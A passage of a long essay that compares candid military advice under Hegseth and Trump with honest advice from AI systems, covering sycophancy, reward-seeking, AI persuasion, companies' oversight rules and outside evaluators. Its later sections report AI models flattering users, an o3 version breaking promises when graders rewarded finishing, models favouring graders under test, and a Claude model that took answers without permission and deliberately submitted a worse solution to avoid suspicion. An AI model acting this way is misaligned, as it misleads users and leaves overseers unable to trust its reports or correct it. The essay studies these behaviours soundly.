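Caine also called senior officers to his office instead of meeting in the Tank, the Pentagon's secure conference room, because he feared that a sudden meeting there would attract attention. If he saw them separately, each would have known less about the others' doubts. That matters because the law requires the Chairman to pass on another chief's disagreement only when that chief submits it.

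The war began at the end of February and was still going in the summer. Caine had promised to give the Senate committee his personal views if asked, but his testimony that spring was guarded. Raw Story's *Military blind as leading general promotes 'fallacy' to avoid Trump's wrath* cites a *New York Times* report that lawmakers repeatedly asked him the same question over nearly 14 hours of hearings. His evasiveness in public is weak evidence of what he told the president, because an officer who objects forcefully in private may be especially careful at a hearing.

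Axios' *Top U.S. military commander in Middle East advised halting Hormuz bombing* (2026) reports that by July, Caine had privately warned Trump and Hegseth that a shortage of air defense interceptors could make it harder to protect American forces and allies. According to the headline, the commander running the war had also advised halting the Hormuz bombing. Caine's spokesman declined to comment on confidential advice. In August, CNN reported Caine's doubts about airpower.

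Other senior officers objected in writing that month. The defense secretary's orders book, a classified document the Pentagon usually produces twice a month, sets out where ships, aircraft and troops will go. The August 14 edition extended some deployments in the Middle East into 2027. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that the commanders for Europe, the Pacific and Latin America, along with the Navy's top officer, Admiral Daryl Caudle, replied with a "non-concur", meaning they disagreed but would carry out the order. The leaders of the Army and Air Force concurred but warned of significant risk. One person familiar with the document said some officers had been more candid than usual.

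These replies suggest that top officers have not generally fallen silent. Eighteen months after Brown's dismissal, four senior officers disagreed with Hegseth in writing. Caudle advised him that the Navy could not sustain its support for the war and that barely a quarter of its destroyers were ready to deploy.

The replies do not settle the matter, though, because they were about ships and troops that the officers wanted for their own commands. Hegseth knows that commanders always want more, so he can discount a bare "non-concur." Caudle's destroyer figure is more useful because Hegseth can check it. It is also easier to object to lending out a carrier than to the president's reasons for the war, and in the reported replies the officers did not discuss whether more bombing would make Iran give in. They sent the replies to Hegseth, and it is not clear how much of the content reached Trump.

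### The firing of General Sylvia

*The Atlantic* reported on October 28, 2026 that Lieutenant General Brett Sylvia had lost his job as the Joint Staff's head of strategy, plans and policy, the post McGee had held. Brest (2026) noted in *Hegseth dismisses top military strategist from Joint Chiefs* that Trump was then considering what to do about Iran after the following week's elections. Someone who knew only these two facts might have assumed that Sylvia had argued against new strikes.

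The Joint Staff first confirmed that Sylvia was leaving and wished him well. It then withdrew the statement, saying it "did not appropriately reflect the full circumstances". An unnamed Pentagon official told CBS News that Sylvia had failed three polygraph tests about sharing classified information with the press. On October 29, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell announced, without naming Sylvia, that the department had taken personnel action over a leak and referred the matter to the Justice Department.

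On November 3, *Fired general accused of being source for Wall Street Journal, NYT* (Caputo, 2026) described an internal Pentagon report. According to U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *Pentagon fires top general for alleged leaks to the media*, the report says that Sylvia failed four polygraphs and admitted in interviews that he had leaked to two reporters. He allegedly began sharing information about Ukraine and Iran with Michael Gordon of *The Wall Street Journal* in the fall of 2025 and later met him at a diner in Virginia. He also allegedly spoke once to Greg Jaffe of *The New York Times* for an article about Hegseth's removal of military leaders.

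Sylvia does not appear to have answered the accusation in public. The reported admission would be much stronger evidence than the polygraphs, which court-martial rules do not allow, but the only public account of it comes from the department that fired him. By mid-November, the Pentagon had asked the acting Army secretary, Adam Telle, to decide whether to pursue a military case, according to a Washington Post report in EconoTimes' *Pentagon Weighs Possible Prosecution of Army Lt. Gen. Brett Sylvia* (2026).

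Officials disclosed much of this anonymously, including the polygraph results. *Pentagon disclosure about fired general's failed polygraph may have violated privacy laws* (CBS News, 2026) reports that some attorneys think that disclosure may itself have been illegal. Gosztola makes the same criticism in *Leak Outing Fired General As Alleged Leaker Likely Violated Privacy Law* (2026).

If Sylvia gave classified information to reporters, Hegseth had good reason to fire him, and no theory of military candor justifies such leaks. The firing may have had nothing to do with his advice on Iran. The alleged leaks began months before the war, which supports this reading.

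The case could still make other officers more cautious. Hegseth's crackdown on leaks includes extensive polygraph testing, and he had already accused Sims and McGee of leaking and insufficient alignment. An officer who writes a blunt memo against new strikes would be an obvious suspect if someone else leaked it. She may soften the memo or raise the point aloud with one person instead. The crackdown also makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether advice is getting worse, because nearly everything the public knows about Caine's warnings and the August orders book came from people who were not supposed to disclose it.

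### What evidence of softening would look like

Softened advice is hard to detect because a general who calls a plan workable may believe it or may be afraid to say otherwise. Proving that the advice was softened would require a record of what the general thought as well as what the president heard.

The most direct evidence of softened advice would be two versions of the same estimate. If the Joint Staff's analysts expected 500 American deaths and the president's briefing paper a week later said 100, with no new analysis, someone softened the advice. Drafts and covering notes might show who changed the number and why. Historians eventually got such documents for Vietnam, but McMaster's book on the Joint Chiefs came out more than thirty years after the meetings it describes.

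Forecasts offer another test, because an honest forecaster should be too hopeful about as often as too gloomy. If ten independent forecasts were each equally likely to miss in either direction, nine or more would be too hopeful only about 1 percent of the time. But forecasts within one war are not independent, since a single mistaken assumption about Iran's missiles could make all of them wrong. Military planners can also be sincerely overconfident. A run of hopeful errors would therefore be stronger evidence of softened advice if the same officers' internal estimates had been gloomier.

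Comparing officers could also help. If generals with no further promotion ahead of them consistently gave higher casualty estimates than equally well-informed generals who hoped for another post, career concerns would be a likely explanation. The comparison would need many estimates of the same operations, and there may not be enough.

The orders book is probably the most practical place to look for signs of softened advice. It appears about twice a month, and commanders record whether they agree. Someone with access could count the disagreements before and after Brown's dismissal, and after each later removal, and compare the counts with how heavily the Pentagon was drawing on each command. A drop in objections while demands were rising would suggest that officers had become afraid to disagree. A rise in objections would be evidence against that, and there is a hint of one in the August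 edition. The committees that oversee the Pentagon could request the counts in a closed session without asking any officer what he told the president.

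## Candid advice from AI systems

People now ask AI systems such as ChatGPT and Claude for advice about contracts, symptoms, business plans and much else. The companies that build these systems want them to give an honest opinion before a decision and cooperate after it, which is roughly what a president wants from a general.

The companies have borrowed some military terms themselves. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, calls its ranking of instructions a "chain of command". Anthropic, which makes Claude, wants a model that declines a task to do so openly, as a "transparent conscientious objector" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*). Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants Claude to behave, likens refusing to help with an illegitimate power grab to a soldier's refusal to fire on peaceful protesters. These comparisons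 are about orders and refusals. The parallels with career pressure, slow-rolling and testimony to Congress do not come from the companies, and some fit poorly.

### How training can produce flattery

Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to tell users what they want to hear instead of what the evidence supports. An ordinary training method can produce it without anyone intending it. Developers show people pairs of a model's answers and record which ones they prefer. They train a second model to predict those preferences, then adjust the first to produce answers that the second scores highly. If people tend to prefer answers that agree with them, this process rewards agreement along with accuracy and clarity.

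Training can turn people's slight preference for agreeable answers into a strong tendency to agree. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an AI model at first agrees with a mistaken user half the time and corrects him half the time. People who compare the two answers choose the agreeable one 55 percent of the time. The standard mathematical model of such choices gives the agreeable answer a score advantage of ln(55/45), or about 0.2. In theory, training then multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(0.2/β), where β is a setting that controls how closely the AI model stays to its original behavior. If β is 0.1, the odds rise to about 7.4 to 1, and the AI model agrees with the user 88 percent of the time. If β is 0.05, it agrees 98 percent of the time.

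In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues analyzed a set of human ratings and found that people were more likely to prefer a response if it matched the user's views.

In April 2025 an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively sycophantic, although OpenAI's rules prohibited sycophancy (*SpecEval*, 2025). OpenAI withdrew the update within days. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Some expert testers had thought the model seemed slightly off, but OpenAI released it because test users liked it.

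Sycophancy is hard to measure because an adviser who changes an answer may have been persuaded. In *SycEval*, Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) asked three models questions in mathematics and medicine, then challenged their answers. The models adopted the challenger's position in 58.2 percent of cases. They corrected a mistake in 43.5 percent of all cases and gave up a right answer for a wrong one in 14.7 percent. The 14.7 percent figure is the better measure of sycophancy, though a model that gave way to every objection would also have corrected many of its mistakes.

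*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 models with people giving personal advice. The models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than people did. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, those who received flattering advice about a conflict became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the flattering answers as better and trusted the model more, so training a model on their ratings would make it more flattering.

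Developers have since replaced most of these models, but they have not eliminated the problem. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) reports that on October 29, 2026, OpenAI changed the version of GPT-6 that free users get to reduce overly flattering language.

### Pleasing the grader

Developers also score much of a model's work automatically with a grader, which is a program or another model. This creates a pressure that looks more like an officer's worry about promotion, because a model may learn to do what the grader rewards even when its developers want something else. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking and defines it as the degree to which a model's behavior depends on its beliefs about what the grader prefers. "Belief" here means only information the model has absorbed and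 acts on.

Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model that follows the grader and one that follows its developers behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. Researchers from OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research therefore trained two copies of the same model on invented documents in which the two conflicted. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and in the other's, these preferences were reversed. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that the model could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

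They tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of training, all before any safety training. A late version broke the promise 87 percent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9 percent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40 and 24 percent. More training had made the model much more responsive to what the grader rewarded.

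The late version's honesty depended on whether honesty seemed advantageous. The invented documents did not teach it to break promises, since it had broken them about as often before it saw any. In coding tests where the documents set the grader's preferences against another party's, the model increasingly sided with the grader as training continued. Its responses to conflicts between other parties changed comparatively little, so it had not simply become more suggestible.

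Reward-seeking resembles the yes-men problem, in which a subordinate who knows the boss's opinion reports something close to it. In both cases, whoever hands out the rewards gets agreement and may mistake it for good work. But a general who softens an estimate is usually thinking about the next job, while past rewards have shaped the model's behavior before anyone asks it a question. Højmark and colleagues allow for a model more like the ambitious officer, which pleases graders to protect some other objective, such as avoiding modification. Their method cannot distinguish that model from one that seeks approval for its own sake.

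The experiments were about code and promises, so they do not show that models soften advice to users for the same reason. However, they demonstrate that researchers can make two copies of a model, change only what each has learned about the rewards, and compare the answers. Nobody can run that test on officers, so a historian who wants to know whether fear changed a general's casualty estimate has to look for drafts and memos.

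### Steering the person who asked

An adviser can also push too hard. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured how persuasive an AI system can be when told to persuade. Participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy positions on a 100-point scale before and after a text conversation with either an AI system or a human persuader, which typically lasted about 14 minutes. The researchers compared the change in their ratings with that of people who had chatted with an AI system about something unrelated.

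The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of preparation, and could win up to £1,000. Most returned after practicing against the AI that had beaten them. The table gives the results in percentage points.

| Human persuaders | Change in opinion they produced | AI's lead over them |
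|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's advantage seems to have come mostly from how much information it gave. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI's replies to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. In a separate experiment with real money, the AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations to Save the Children.

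These results extend beyond one company's model. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two survey experiments with 19,145 participants, in which seven models from four companies were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok was the least.

Hackenburg and colleagues told their models to persuade, which is not how people usually set up an adviser. In 2025 OpenAI adopted a rule that its models should not steer users in pursuit of an agenda, as part of the revision announced in *Sharing the latest Model Spec*. But the researchers' finding about quantity also bears on honest advice. A user who receives 300 words of facts in a second has little chance of checking them and will probably not notice a missing option. Peter Feaver and Richard Kohn told officers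 not to omit options to push a president toward a favorite. The same rule makes sense for an AI adviser, though the persuasion experiments measured the effect of arguments, not omissions.

### Disagreeing and then accepting the decision

On October 29, 2026, OpenAI revised the Model Spec, its public document on how its models should behave. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026) reports that OpenAI added a rule on human oversight at the highest level, where no instruction in a conversation can override it. The model must cooperate when authorized people monitor, correct, replace or stop it, and may not hide relevant information from them or evade monitoring. It may not put its own judgment above their legitimate decisions, even when it is confident. If it disagrees, it should raise the concern through a proper channel, if there is one.

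The last condition matters a great deal because an AI system can reach its developer only if the developer has built a way to do so, whereas section 151 of title 10 gives a service chief who disagrees with the Chairman a route to the president. In an ordinary chat, the user is often the only person the AI system can tell.

OpenAI applies a similar idea to users' own decisions. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage in which the company wants the model to raise overlooked consequences and help the user reflect. But even if the model expects the user to change their mind, it should not act as though they already have. Mowshowitz's blunter summary is that the AI should warn people that they are being idiots but let them be idiots.

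A user's right to make bad decisions is close to the civilians' right to be wrong, but the reasons are different. A president may make bad decisions about a war because voters chose the president and can choose another, while a user may do so with his own money because it is his. The user's reason gets weaker when his decision harms other people, and OpenAI has separate rules on minimizing harm for such cases.

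In one of OpenAI's examples, a user who once asked the model not to let him order sweets on impulse now asks it to order a lava cake. Ordering the cake without comment ignores the earlier request, and refusing outright applies it too strictly. OpenAI prefers that the model ask whether he means this as an exception or wants to wait before deciding. It also tells the model not to turn a request for help into an unwanted lecture. Officers, too, must judge when they have made their case.

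Mowshowitz thinks many of the new examples are too easy to teach much about difficult cases, and the cake example seems to support this. A harder case would be a shop owner who asks for help applying for a loan, secured by her house, to pay for an expansion that the model's own figures suggest will fail. She has heard the warning and wants to go ahead. The general principle implies that the model should help her write a good application. It is less clear whether the model should repeat the warning a week later, when she sends it worse sales figures. A good military adviser would, because the figures are new information.

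Anthropic allows its models more room to refuse. Under its constitution, Claude may disagree with Anthropic, object through legitimate channels, and decline tasks it judges sufficiently unethical, but it may not use lying or sabotage to resist correction or shutdown. Anthropic also does not want Claude to do a task badly while implying that this is its best work, which AI researchers call sandbagging and officers would recognize as slow-rolling.

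Anthropic's approach to Claude falls between two positions in the military debate. On refusing tasks, it is close to Andrew Milburn, who would let an officer refuse an immoral order as long as the officer does so openly. On accepting correction, it is closer to Feaver, since Claude must not fight a decision to retrain it even if it thinks the decision is mistaken. This combination is easier to defend for an AI system than for a general, because a user can usually get a declined task done another way, while nobody else may be able to move an army in time if its general refuses.

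OpenAI prefers a chain of command because it doesn't want models to decide for themselves what would benefit humanity. *Our approach to the Model Spec* calls benefiting humanity "OpenAI's goal, not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously". Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules with Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue, although both companies use some of each. The contrast resembles the old argument over whether control of the military should rest on rules or on officers' professionalism.

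In September 2026, Microsoft published a 37-page draft code for its future models, as Revell (2026) reported in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, called the code a constitution of sorts in a Reuters interview carried in Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026). The code ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). A model must accept shutdown and must fail a task rather than work around a rule. These provisions cover what a model does after people decide, but an adviser's value depends at least as much on what it tells them beforehand.

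All three companies want people to have the final word, but a written rule does not guarantee that a model will follow it. OpenAI acknowledges that the models it sells do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec, and when Microsoft published its draft, it had not yet used it in training.

### Outside evaluators as a second audience

An American general answers to both Congress and the president. An AI system also answers to more than one party. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the limits for its models, the businesses that build on them direct them within those limits, and users direct them within whatever room is left. These parties are ranked, whereas Congress is not below the president in a chain of command, and the president cannot rewrite its powers.

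Outside evaluators are a closer match for Congress. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, access similar to an employee's. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic compared these evaluators to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), the company made agreements with METR and three other groups in November 2026 that let it redact confidential information and ask for publication delays.

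Like a Senate committee, these evaluators can learn, and make public, things that the people in charge might prefer to keep private. Some have already published unwelcome findings. Højmark and other researchers at Apollo, one of OpenAI's four assessors, reported in a paper they wrote with OpenAI staff that the late version of o3 had broken promises.

METR has much less authority than Congress, whose power comes from the Constitution and which can refuse to fund a program or promote an officer. METR is inside Anthropic because Anthropic agreed to it. It has no vote on the company's budget, and nobody elected it. Comparing METR to bank examiners also overstates its authority, because examiners have legal backing.

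It is also unclear who corresponds to the military witness. METR can question Anthropic's employees and read the company's records, and those employees are probably the nearest equivalent of officers who owe a legislature honest answers. Evaluators can also question the model, but they would have to check its promise to be frank like any other output, whereas a nominee who promises the Senate his personal views risks his reputation if he breaks that promise.

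A second overseer may even make candor harder to measure. Højmark and colleagues count tests and monitors as graders, along with parts of training, so a reward-seeking model might treat an outside evaluator as one more grader to please. They found signs of this when models recognized the setup as a test. One model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that. They also cite an Anthropic report about a Claude Mythos model that obtained the correct answers without permission and then deliberately submitted a worse solution, saying that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

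Senators have a similar problem with an officer who says what the committee wants to hear, and they can partly deal with it by asking other officers. An evaluator can do better by looking at how the model behaves when nothing suggests it is being tested. This depends on access to records of real use, which raises privacy problems, and on the model being unable to tell tests from real use.

### Where the comparison breaks down

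Some of the usual remedies for softened advice do not work on AI models, because a model has no pension, next posting or oath. A fixed term of office, for example, would not help if training has already rewarded the model for agreeing. Developers instead have to change what they reward, such as by giving more weight to questions with checkable answers. Users, like presidents, can also get more candid advice by asking for an assessment before giving their own opinion.

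Officers swear an oath to a Constitution that also binds the president, but Anthropic wrote Claude's constitution and can revise it, and OpenAI has already published eight versions of the Model Spec. If a company decided that its models should be less frank about its own products, no older commitment would override that decision, and the public could object only if it found out.

Retraining a model also differs from dismissing an officer. Admiral Denfeld kept his opinions after President Truman removed him in 1949, and a House committee defended his right to state them. A developer that dislikes a model's advice can train a version that no longer gives it. When the advice is biased, this can be much better than replacing the adviser and hoping the next one doesn't share the bias. But retraining can also remove an accurate warning, and the new model will retain no record of it.

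Retraining may not work as intended. Højmark and colleagues warn that if a reward-seeking model misbehaves and developers train against it, the model may learn only that graders punish the behavior in that setting. Officers can learn the same lesson when a colleague is dismissed. For example, they may still have objections but stop putting them in writing.

Unlike a general, a single model advises a very large number of people at once. A general who habitually asks for too many troops affects one theater of war, and the other chiefs may disagree. OpenAI's October update changed the tone of GPT-6's advice for its free users in one step. A second opinion from another copy of the model adds little, because both copies have the same training and probably the same blind spots. A model from another company is a better check, although it may have learned from much of the same material.

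Sycophancy is easier to detect in an AI model than in a general, because an analyst can ask identical copies of the model the same question many times without any copy remembering the earlier answers. Suppose she asks 200 fresh copies, given the same facts, how many troops a mission needs. She tells half that the president thinks 20,000 will be enough and the other half that he thinks 60,000 will be. If the average answers are 30,000 and 50,000, the president's stated opinion has moved the advice by 20,000 troops, half the difference between his two figures. Some movement could be reasonable, since the president's view might contain real information, but she can test for this by telling the copies that he picked the number at random.

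A model's account of its own reasons is weaker evidence than a general's. Generals can lie or misremember, but they can say what they thought at the time, and other people's notes may confirm it. A model can act on what it has learned about a grader without mentioning it. In the tests of o3, the two versions reasoned openly about the grader in 30 to 32 percent of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 percent. Even visible reasoning often does not lead clearly to the final action. Højmark and colleagues therefore relied on the model's behavior instead of asking it for its reasons.

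The most basic objection to the comparison is that it treats models as if they had convictions. A general who advises against a war believes it will go badly, but a model that produces the same sentence may not believe anything in that sense, so praising its candor or calling its refusal dissent may be misleading. An unsigned commentary titled *Claude's Constitution* (2026), the same title as the Anthropic document it discusses, objects to terms such as "conscientious objector" and "character" for this reason. It argues that they make a refusal look like the model's personal choice and a failure look like the model's mistake, when Anthropic is responsible for both. It would call refusals "service denials".

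The commentary is right about responsibility. An officer who gives dishonest advice deserves much of the blame, but when an AI system flatters a user into a bad investment, it makes more sense to ask what its developer rewarded and whether the developer tested for flattery. Talk of a model's integrity can distract from those questions.

The objection is weaker against the parts of the comparison that concern behavior. A bathroom scale that reads five pounds low gives bad information even though it has no motives. Similarly, a user can reasonably ask whether a model's advice changes when he reveals his opinion, and whether the model carries out a decision it has argued against, without settling what the model believes. Feaver's theory of shirking is useful here because it also predicts what agents do without depending on their motives.

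Other parts of the military arrangement do depend on convictions. A resignation in protest means something because the officer gives up a career for a belief, and it is hard to see what a model would give up. Part of the case for letting an officer refuse an immoral order is also that carrying it out would harm the officer. Unless someone shows that models can be harmed in a comparable way, the case for letting them refuse has to rest on the harm to others that refusing prevents.
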